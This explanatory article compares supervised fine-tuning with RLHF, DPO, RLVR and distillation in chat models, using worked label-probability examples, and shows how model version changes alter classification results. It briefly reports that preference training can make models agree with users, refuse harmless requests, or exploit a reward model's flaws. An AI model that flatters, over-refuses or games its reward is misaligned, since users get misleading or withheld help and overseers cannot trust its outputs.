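# RLHF and supervised fine-tuning in deployed chat models: effects on classification and on comparing versions

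## Chat models, classification and the two kinds of training

A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests as well as continue text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them for conversation and for classification, which means giving each text in a collection one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. Developers replace their models every few months, and the replacement often labels texts differently. For example, two versions given the same instructions might disagree on 150 of 1,000 texts. One possible cause is a change in the training method. The two methods people usually have in mind are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it to produce answers that people are likely to prefer.

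The disagreement can be far larger than 150 in 1,000. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) used the same prompt to have several versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus judge papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, put 82% of a small sample on the accept side, while Opus 5.5, released that September, put 12% there. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share fell by 52 percentage points. Part of the drop was associated with the written critiques, since those from Opus 5.5 received lower ratings even when a third model did the rating. Guo's experiments did not examine training, so they don't show which training step produced the harsher critiques.

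Newer versions do not always judge more harshly than older ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions from three families of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) judged the same research proposals. The newer version was more lenient in the Qwen family. Switching versions changed between 37% and 59% of the top-30% selection, depending on the family.

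### Base models and token probabilities

Training begins with text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model learns to predict each token from those before it. In *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, Lambert puts the usual quantity at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A language model trained only in this way is called a base model. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

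A base model has no particular tendency to answer. Lambert shows this with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model made from that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

A base model given a film review to classify may continue the review, because more review text often follows a film review on the web. The model may well be able to tell from the text whether the review is praise or complaint, but it doesn't output a label.

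### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model further to make those answers more probable. People write some of the answers and existing models write others. When the requests are instructions, this is usually called instruction tuning. Lambert describes it as teaching the model a question-and-answer format and, often, particular sequences of tokens. If many examples pair a request for a label with a single-word answer, the model becomes more likely to give single-word labels.

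RLHF trains a model on answers that it produces itself. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts, as a score, how much people would prefer an answer. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Nobody has to write the ideal answer, which helps when quality is easy to recognise and hard to describe. But the score only approximates what people want, and Lambert lists agreeing with the user and refusing harmless requests among the habits it can encourage.

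RLHF normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so "SFT versus RLHF" usually means SFT alone compared with SFT followed by RLHF. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this order for the models in ChatGPT, with supervised fine-tuning of a base model on a broad set of ideal responses followed by reinforcement learning. The rewards come from several sources, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Two deployed versions may therefore both have had SFT and RLHF and still differ in the examples, the rewards or the weight given to each reward.

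### Classifying one film review

To get a sentiment label for a review such as "The first hour drags, but the last scene is worth the ticket," a person writes a prompt, the text that the model receives. A reasonable prompt is an instruction to determine the review's sentiment and answer with one word, positive or negative, followed by the review. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes this as constrained text completion, in which the model still predicts what comes next and the prompt makes a label the likely continuation.

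There are two ways to get a label from a chat model. The simpler one is to let the model write an answer, then search it for the words "positive" and "negative". Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, accepted an answer only if it contained exactly one of the possible labels. An answer such as "mostly positive, with some negative points" got no label.

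The other way is to stop before the model writes anything and look at the probabilities of the label tokens. Say the older version gives "positive" 0.48 and "negative" 0.44, with the remaining 0.08 spread over all other tokens. The label is positive. If the newer version gives 0.44 and 0.48, the label is negative, though only four hundredths of probability have moved from one word to the other. A shift of that size would leave a rave review at 0.97 where it was. So a small change in training can flip many labels in a collection full of mixed reviews and almost none in a collection of clear ones. (Whether a probability of 0.97 means that the model is right 97% of the time is a separate matter, calibration.)

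Comparing the probabilities of label tokens always produces a label, even when the model would have written something else. Pecher and colleagues found that with minimal prompts, which neither stated the task nor listed the labels, one Llama model gave the label tokens probabilities between about 10<sup>-5</sup> and 10<sup>-31</sup>. Picking the larger of two such numbers is close to guessing at random, although some models still scored well.

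The prompt can also include solved examples. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) uses the standard terms "zero-shot" for a prompt with no examples and "few-shot" for a prompt with some. For the film review, a few-shot prompt might first show two other reviews marked positive and two marked negative. The examples change only the text from which the model predicts, not its parameters, and they don't carry over to the next request.

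Pecher and colleagues measured how solved examples and instruction tuning each affect classification. They tested five small models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, on tasks that included classifying sentences from film reviews, with ten wordings of each type of prompt. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by roughly 6 to 21% on average with full instructions, and by 1 to 15% with minimal prompts. Two solved examples per label gave the most consistent improvement of anything they tried. They note that some of the gain from instruction tuning may be spurious, because the tuning data may have contained the test questions. They also found that wrapping the prompt in the model's own chat format improved the written answers but made the token-probability method worse. Comparing one version's written answers with the other's token probabilities would therefore mix this effect with the effect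 of training.

### The other meaning of "fine-tuning"

Before chat models, people built text classifiers by taking a smaller language model such as BERT, adding a layer with one output per label, and training the whole model on thousands of labelled texts. This is also called fine-tuning. It produces a dedicated classifier that can do only one task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a chat model instead uses a broad mixture of requests and answers, perhaps with no film reviews among them, and the labels are given later, in the prompt. A finding that "fine-tuned models classify better" usually concerns dedicated classifiers and has no bearing on how SFT compares with RLHF.

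*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares the two approaches on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 (short phrases) and IMDB (whole reviews). BERT and its relative RoBERTa were trained on 47,144 labelled texts from SST-2 and 25,000 from IMDB, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given only prompts. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and then averages over the labels. A perfect score is 100.

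| Classifier | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled reviews | 94.42 | 93.43 |
| RoBERTa, trained on labelled reviews | 93.59 | 94.84 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 87.00 | 96.11 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 90.45 | 96.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, zero-shot | 91.78 | 96.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, few-shot | 94.41 | 96.48 |

On whole reviews, the prompted chat models did slightly better than the dedicated classifiers, and adding solved examples made almost no difference. On short phrases, the dedicated classifiers did better, but examples closed much of the gap for GPT-4o and all of it for Claude. Both chat models have since had successors, so the exact margins are dated. However, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (November 2026) still found fine-tuning ahead on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels.

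### What counts as a version

A version, or snapshot, is one fixed release of a deployed model. One product name often covers several versions. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, all under the same name and each with new post-training (the training that follows the base model). Programmers using OpenAI's API can choose a dated release, but *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts three of these under the name GPT-4o and warns that the default can change with each new one. Companies also retire old versions, and nobody outside the company can then repeat comparisons that used them.

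The remedy is to request a snapshot by its exact identifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* documentation describes snapshots as a way to lock in a specific version of the model. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights (the model's learned numbers) and the configuration behind an identifier never change. Some older Claude models also have a short alias that points to the most recent snapshot, so the version behind it can change. Anthropic warns that even with a fixed identifier, the software that routes requests, the safety filters and the procedure that picks tokens can change. These changes can cause small differences in behaviour without any new training.

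Some differences also arise by chance. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one fixed version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each of 50 pairs of answers ten times, with identical inputs and deliberate randomness switched off. Its verdict flipped 6.4% of the time on average, and all the flips fell on ten of the pairs. If labels for film reviews varied as much, which depends on how many of the reviews are borderline, chance alone could account for about sixty differences in 1,000. The change Guo found was much larger than chance variation. A second run of each Opus version changed the accept-or-reject decision for one paper, whereas replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 changed it for 15 of 22.

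### Capability and behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do under favourable conditions, while its behaviour is what it does when asked in a particular way. The labels it assigns are behaviour, so they can change drastically even when its capability does not.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) report the best-known case in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half were prime and half composite. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version answered "composite" almost every time. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse at mathematics. The paper also reports mismatch, its term for the share of prompts on which two versions give different final answers, regardless of which is right.

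Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disagreed. An earlier form of the test had contained only primes, so they added 500 composite numbers with no small factors. The March version nearly always called these numbers prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. They argued that neither version could do the task and that the change was in the default answer.

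The March version's 84% probably reflects the choice of numbers. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two in three composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that looks only at the last digit, and calls everything else prime, would score about 84% on such a set. The high score is therefore not evidence that the March version really tested for primes, but it doesn't prove that the model used the last-digit rule either. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its worked answers and found the logic mostly sound.

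Zhang and Yang found a cleaner example in the update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made the scores nearly useless, but it could still find faults. Its written reasons addressed each proposal individually, and when the prompt asked for a list of defects and no score, the number of defects separated good proposals from flawed ones at least as well as before. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in the scores.

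Narayanan and Kapoor held that chat models acquire their capabilities in the initial training on text, and that later fine-tuning only brings them out or suppresses them. This was a fair summary in 2023 but is too strong now, because many developers have added a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the answer determines the score. Lambert credits this stage with raising ability on questions that have checkable answers. When a 2026 version labels texts differently from its predecessor, both its habits and its abilities may have changed, and counting the differing labels cannot distinguish the two kinds of change.

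## How supervised fine-tuning and RLHF change a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF both make some answers more probable and others less, but they determine the size and direction of each change differently. Starting from the same model and the same film review, the two methods can therefore change the label probabilities differently. For a one-word label, these changes are simple enough to calculate by hand.

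### The SFT loss

An SFT example consists of a prompt, x, and a demonstration, y, which is an answer for the model to imitate. The demonstration is a sequence of tokens y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>, …, y<sub>T</sub>. Training lowers a number called the loss. Written out in full, the formula that Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give for one example is:

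loss = −[log p(y<sub>1</sub> | x) + log p(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) + … + log p(y<sub>T</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>T−1</sub>)]

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the demonstration's next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the demonstration is two tokens, "Negative" and the marker that ends an answer. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the loss is 1.20 + 0.11 = 1.31. The loss would be zero only if both probabilities were 1.

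Developers train base models with the same formula. For SFT, they change the data and leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum (prompt masking), so the model learns to write answers rather than predict what users ask. They also use a much lower learning rate, the setting that scales each parameter change. For example, the learning rate of the open model OLMo 2 peaked at 3 × 10<sup>-4</sup> in the initial training and at 1 × 10<sup>-5</sup> in SFT (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

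During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from its own output. This mismatch is called exposure bias. It makes no difference to a one-word label, but a model that writes a paragraph of reasoning before its label can make an early mistake and then continue a text unlike any demonstration.

The standard historical example of the whole procedure is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3 and described in 2022, several months before ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts. Some of these prompts came from users of OpenAI's API, and the contractors wrote the rest. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The model began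 to overfit after the first pass, as measured by its loss on held-out demonstrations, but further passes still improved the ratings that people gave its answers. The researchers chose the final SFT model using scores from the next stage's reward model, so human preferences had already influenced the model that served as their purely supervised comparison.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

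RLHF begins with comparisons between responses. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of a rater choosing between two one-sentence answers to why the sky is blue. One explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, and the other mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The rater picks the first.

For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Most of the answers came from SFT models. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons.

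The reward model fitted to these choices gives each answer a single number, r. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Suppose the reward model scores three answers to a request for a review's sentiment, giving 1.0 to "Negative", 0.6 to "It depends" and 0.2 to "Positive". The formula predicts that raters would prefer "Negative" to "Positive" 69% of the time and "It depends" to "Positive" 60% of the time. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

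Much as in SFT, training changes the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss, here taken over all pairs. The loss for a pair is −log P(the chosen answer preferred to the rejected one). With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 if the rater chose "Negative" over "Positive" and 1.17 if the rater chose "Positive". The reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into the score. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, even for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, because training a larger one could be unstable.

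A reward model can only reproduce what is in the comparisons it is trained on. Lambert lists several biases that pass from the comparisons into the finished model, including preferences for long answers and certain formatting. Increasingly, the raters are language models. Lambert says a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and AI preference data as the reverse.

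### Sampling answers and updating with PPO

In the last stage, the model being trained receives new prompts and writes its own answers, and the reward model scores them. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts here, with no human labels attached. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters according to a rule that, for each sampled answer, has two factors:

push = (reward − baseline) × (the direction that makes this answer more probable)

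Policy-gradient reinforcement learning (RL) amounts to SFT on the model's own answers, with each answer weighted by its advantage. The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the reward the model usually gets on that prompt. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, answers with a negative advantage become less probable, and answers whose reward equals the baseline have no effect.

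Ouyang and colleagues used a version called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It adds a value model, which supplies the baseline by estimating, at each token, the reward still to come. It also adds clipping, which removes the incentive to keep changing the probabilities of answers in the same batch once they have moved by more than a set proportion. For example, with a 20% limit, if an above-average answer had probability 0.30 when the model wrote it, raising that probability beyond 0.36 brings no further benefit. Lambert notes that developers often take only one training step per batch, in which case clipping has no effect.

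The more important restraint is the KL penalty (named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another). It compares the model's current probability for an answer with the probability that a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model, gives to the same answer:

adjusted reward = r − β × log(current probability / reference probability)

The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the reward is adjusted for changes in an answer's probability. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of "Negative" from 0.3 to 0.6, its reward falls from 1.0 to 0.93, because the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69. If the probability of "Positive" has halved, from 0.5 to 0.25, its reward rises by 0.07. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, which also limits how much probability the highest-scoring answer can gain.

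The penalty exists because the reward model was trained only on answers from models close to the SFT model, and its scores are unreliable for answers far from those. Without some limit, training tends to find answers that score well but that people don't like, a failure called over-optimization. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token. They also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates, a step that doesn't depend on human preferences, because RLHF alone had lowered performance on some public test sets. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this addition.

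### One update by hand

A model classifying a mixed review might give "Positive" a probability of 0.5, "Negative" 0.3 and "It depends" 0.2. The model computes a raw score for each option, called a logit, and a fixed formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one logit by 0.7 without changing the others roughly doubles that option's odds.

SFT on the demonstration "Negative" pushes that answer's logit up by one minus its probability and every other logit down by that answer's own probability. RL uses the earlier rewards of 0.2 for "Positive", 1.0 for "Negative" and 0.6 for "It depends". The average reward, weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. The average push on each logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds 0.52. For "Positive", that is 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.52) = −0.16.

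| | "Positive" | "Negative" | "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| SFT: push on the logit | −0.500 | +0.700 | −0.200 |
| SFT: probability after one full step | 0.283 | 0.564 | 0.153 |
| RL: reward | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RL: push on the logit | −0.160 | +0.144 | +0.016 |
| RL: probability after one full step | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.208 |

The label changes to "Negative" after the SFT step and stays "Positive" after the RL step, but this difference is partly due to step size, which developers set separately for each method. The pattern of the updates is therefore more informative than their size.

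In the "It depends" column, SFT lowers the probability because it raises only the demonstrated answer and lowers every other answer, good or bad. RL raises it slightly because the answer's reward of 0.6 is above the average of 0.52. In general, RL raises the logit of every answer with an above-average reward, in proportion to how far the reward exceeds the average and how often the model already gives that answer. This matters to someone who wants one of two labels, because a version that answers "It depends" more often leaves more texts unlabeled.

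The factor for how often the model already gives an answer has a large effect when the answer is rare. Suppose "Negative" had started at 0.01, with "Positive" at 0.79 and "It depends" at 0.20. SFT would then push "Negative" up by 0.99, harder than before. RL would push it up by only 0.007, because the model would write that answer, and could be rewarded for it, only about once in a hundred attempts. Developers run SFT first partly because it makes acceptable answers common enough for RL to reinforce.

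The RL pushes in the table are averages over many samples, and a single sample can push the logits differently. For example, one sampled "Negative" with an advantage of 0.48 pushes the three logits by −0.24, +0.336 and −0.096, which is the SFT push times 0.48. On its own, this sample lowers the logit for "It depends". Two runs of the same RLHF recipe can therefore produce somewhat different models, particularly for answers with rewards near the average.

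The small rise of "It depends" would also be temporary. As "Negative" gains probability, the average reward rises, and once the average passes 0.6, the same rule lowers the probability of "It depends". With unlimited training and no KL penalty, both methods would end with nearly all the probability on "Negative". In this example, the two methods produce different final probabilities only because training stops early or a penalty limits how far the model changes. In practice, at least one of these is normally true.

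In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits for every prompt, so an update on one review also changes the answers to other reviews and to requests that have nothing to do with films. Preference training on general conversation can therefore change the labels in a classification task that no rater saw.

### Differences between the two methods

SFT trains a model to imitate text from another source, so it can introduce wording or an output format the model would almost never have produced by itself. RLHF trains the model on its own answers and mostly shifts probability among those it already gives.

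SFT and RLHF also treat bad answers differently. An SFT example doesn't show which of the other answers are worse. In the worked update, SFT lowered "Positive" more than "It depends" only because "Positive" was already more common. In RLHF, a poor answer gets a low reward, which directly lowers its probability. Lambert calls this negative feedback and lists it as an advantage of RLHF.

SFT on wrong answers can improve a model. Hou and colleagues trained a model on correct solutions to mathematics problems, then added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers to the training set. SFT cannot mark these solutions as wrong and makes them more probable, yet the model's scores on other kinds of reasoning improved. They suggest that many of the failed solutions contained correct intermediate steps.

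Finally, the SFT loss has a separate term for each token of the demonstration, while a reward model normally gives one score to the complete answer. Suppose an answer consists of a one-token label and a two-sentence explanation of 29 tokens. In SFT, the label accounts for one of the thirty loss terms. In RLHF, the label and explanation share one reward, and a rater may prefer a clearly explained wrong label to a correct label with no explanation. The update then makes the wrong label more probable along with the explanation. PPO's value model can divide the credit unevenly among the tokens, but it too learns only from the reward for the whole answer. Preference training can therefore change a model's labels even if every rater was judging style.

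These differences in mechanism don't show how differently the finished models behave, because the two methods usually also get different amounts and kinds of data. Hou and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the method from that of the data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and twelve other reasoning tasks. Their RL, which used automatic checks of the answers instead of human preferences, raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL in mathematics but worse on the other tasks, though RL had used eight attempts per problem. When SFT had as many solutions as RL had attempts, about 138,000, it matched RL on the other tasks, and it did better than RL when the solutions came from a suitable mixture of sources.

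The lower SFT scores may not reliably measure reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the RL-trained model scored 45.7, while one of the SFT models, trained on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B, scored 1.1. Guessing would score around 10, so most of that model's answers were probably in a format the scoring program couldn't read. The experiment also covers only reasoning scores, so it doesn't show that SFT with enough data would reproduce habits that come from human preferences, such as agreeing with the user.

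### Fine-tuning on top-rated samples

Several methods combine parts of SFT and RLHF. The simplest is rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to each prompt, often 10 to 30, a reward model scores them, and the developer runs ordinary SFT on the best ones. If the best answer to the mixed review is "Negative", the push on the three logits is −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2, the same as if a person had written "Negative" as a demonstration. The loss is the same as in SFT, but the model writes the training answers, and they are chosen using a reward model based on human preferences.

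A developer can keep the best answer to each prompt for training, or the best answers overall. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, the five highest-scoring answers overall include two to the third prompt and none to the fifth. If reward models tend to score answers about clear-cut reviews higher than answers about mixed ones, keeping the best answers overall would leave the mixed reviews out of the training data, and those are the reviews on which model versions are most likely to disagree.

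A company can also skip the fine-tuning and use best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This changes the labels that users receive without changing the model.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, uses the same preference pairs as RLHF but needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It starts from a mathematical result: for any reward and any β, one can write down the model that strikes the best balance between high reward and a small KL penalty. Turned around, the formula expresses the reward of an answer through the model's own probabilities, as β × log(current probability / reference probability), plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula makes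 the shared term cancel, and the loss for one pair becomes:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(chosen) / p<sub>ref</sub>(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p<sub>ref</sub>(rejected))])

Here σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), p is the current model's probability and p<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's. The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model. The updates are strongest for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

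In the worked example, suppose a rater preferred "Negative" to "Positive". DPO's first step raises the logit of "Negative" and lowers that of "Positive" by 0.5 × β each. It leaves the logit of the unlisted answer, "It depends", unchanged because the pair doesn't include that answer. With the same opinion about the same review, SFT lowered that logit and RL raised it.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. With longer answers, training often widens this gap by lowering both probabilities, the rejected answer's more. The lost probability may go to answers that appear in no pair. Lambert calls this preference displacement and says its practical impact is not well known. He also reports that DPO performed slightly worse than RL in several comparisons, though he considers the choice of data more important than the choice of algorithm.

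Preference pairs can come from other models instead of from human raters or the model being trained. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion, on the theory that the contrast between good and poor answers is what matters. In this kind of "preference training", no person expresses a preference about any particular answer.

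### Automatic checks and GRPO

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the sampling and updating of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program. For a math problem, the program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For code, it runs tests. Texts with trusted labels would work equally well, since a program can check whether the model's label matches.

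RLVR often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't use PPO's value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Every token of an answer receives the same advantage, even the tokens of a sound reasoning step in a wrong answer.

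If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Many developers therefore choose prompts that the starting model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. They may go over the same prompts hundreds of times, whereas SFT normally makes one or two passes. Many also drop the KL penalty, since a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model. As a result, a version with a long RLVR stage can end up much further from its SFT model than a version trained with RLHF alone.

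For one-word labels, RLVR is close to SFT. If "Negative" is the only correct label, the rewards are 0, 1 and 0, the average is 0.3, and the average pushes (before dividing by the standard deviation) are −0.15, +0.21 and −0.06. These are the SFT pushes multiplied by 0.3, the probability that the model was already right. "It depends" now goes down because the program scores it 0, whereas the reward model scored it 0.6. RLVR and SFT differ more when the model reasons before it answers, because SFT then trains it to imitate someone else's reasoning, while RLVR reinforces any of its own reasoning that ended in the right label.

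### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In its simplest form it is ordinary SFT, with the teacher writing the demonstrations. Lambert reports that model output has largely replaced human writing as the source of SFT answers. For instance, the roughly one million SFT examples for Tülu 3 came mainly from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which had already been through preference training. The earlier InstructGPT used 13,000 prompts with human-written demonstrations.

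A student model can pick up the effects of RLHF through SFT on a teacher's answers, without any RLHF of its own. Suppose the teacher is the model from the worked example after its RL step, with probabilities of 0.437, 0.355 and 0.208, and the student is the original model, with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The teacher answers the same request many times, and the student gets SFT on all the answers. The average push on each of the student's logits is the teacher's probability minus the student's, or −0.063, +0.055 and +0.008. These pushes have the same signs as the RL update and nearly the same proportions. SFT on the human demonstration "Negative" had pushed "It depends" down, but SFT on the teacher's answers pushes it up, because those answers reflect the preference for hedging that the teacher learned from RLHF.

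How much of the teacher's behaviour the student learns depends on which answers the developer keeps. Keeping only the answers "Positive" and "Negative" would remove this habit but might leave others, such as a lean towards one of the two labels. The student is trained to copy the teacher only on the kinds of prompt in the data, although the habit may spread to other prompts because they use the same parameters.

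A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on them directly, so that the target for each token is a full set of probabilities rather than the single token the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, a more recent form, the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities determine which of its tokens to make more or less likely. The student then learns from its own mistakes, as in RL, and gets feedback on every token, as in SFT. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which a developer trains around ten specialised teachers with SFT and RL, then uses this method to merge their skills into a single model. The final training stage of such a model does not fit neatly under either "SFT" or "RLHF".

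The order of the stages is no longer fixed. DeepSeek's recipe for its reasoning model R1 began with SFT on reasoning samples from an earlier RL-trained model, followed by RL with automatic checks. DeepSeek then used the resulting model to write most of about 800,000 selected answers, applied SFT to these, and ran RL again with both automatic checks and preference-based rewards. The model saved just after the second SFT stage already reflects RL, because an RL-trained model wrote most of the SFT data, so comparing it with the final model doesn't measure the full effect of RL.

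### Narrow and broad uses of "RLHF"

In the narrow sense, RLHF is the InstructGPT procedure, which fits a reward model to human comparisons and then uses it to train the chat model with reinforcement learning on its own answers. In the broad sense, the term covers almost any training on preferences. Lambert calls rejection sampling the most basic RLHF technique, though its last step is SFT, and he describes DPO as solving the same problem as RLHF without reinforcement learning. Training on preferences from AI raters is called RLAIF, but writers often count it as RLHF too. In early 2023, people sometimes used "RLHF" for everything done to a model after its initial training.

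The term "SFT" is no more exact, since it can mean training a model to imitate human-written answers, those of its own answers that a reward model scored highest, or the answers of an RLHF-trained teacher. Even if a developer accurately reports that a version had only supervised fine-tuning, that version may still hedge, flatter or refuse like the preference-trained model that wrote its data. To predict how two versions will differ on a set of film reviews, one needs to know the name of the method, who or what wrote the training answers, and what selected or scored them.

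## Finding out how a given version was trained

A version's training history is rarely in one place. The developer may have published part of it in the documentation, part in a report released with the model and part in a blog post, and kept the rest private. It is best to collect what is available before looking at any labels, because anyone who has seen the labels may be tempted to pick the training history that would explain them.

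### Documents to read

The first document to check is the documentation page for the exact model identifier used in the requests, because models with similar names may have been trained differently. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes a base model that replaces two of the original GPT-3 models and was not trained to follow instructions. The older text-davinci-002 did have that training. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* shortens text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", so a reader who looks up that name today will find the wrong model.

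The next source is the system card or model card, in which a developer reports on a release's tests and risks and usually describes its training briefly. Developers of open-weight models often publish a technical report as well, which is the most likely place to find a full training recipe. A few projects also release their training code and data, which are the best evidence because a reader can check what the developer ran instead of relying on a summary.

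Release notes cover changes made after launch. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API, with no change of name. OpenAI described the effects, including a more measured tone and important information placed first, but not the training that produced them. Someone who used GPT-5.2 Instant to label half a collection in January and the other half in March may have used two different models.

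The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained a model on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a "model dependencies" field, where developers list any earlier model they modified to make the new one. Anthropic entered "Not applicable". This helps identify the base model, but it doesn't rule out that other models wrote some of the training answers.

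Web pages change and disappear, so a dated copy of each document is worth saving. OpenAI has taken down the most important source on its 2022 models, and only an archived copy remains.

### What to record

Six entries cover most of what matters for a comparison:

- the base model, because two versions built on different base models can differ for reasons unrelated to chat training
- the source of the SFT answers (people, the model itself or another model)
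- the source of the reward (human raters, AI raters, automatic checks or a mixture)
- the algorithm, such as PPO, DPO or GRPO
- the order of the stages
- any updates after release

Each entry is then graded "stated" if the developer says it about this particular version, "inferred" if it follows from something else, such as a remark about the company's models in general or a report on the previous version, and "unknown" otherwise. If a developer says it used reinforcement learning but not where the reward came from, the entry can be split into a stated part and an unknown part.

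Repeated claims and a version's own behaviour deserve less weight as evidence of how it was trained than they usually get. A hundred users who say that a version had RLHF count as one source if they all rely on the same blog post. A model's repetitiveness can't be used as evidence that it had RLHF if the aim is to find out whether RLHF made it repetitive. In 2022, many people who studied OpenAI's models made both mistakes.

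### The case of text-davinci-002

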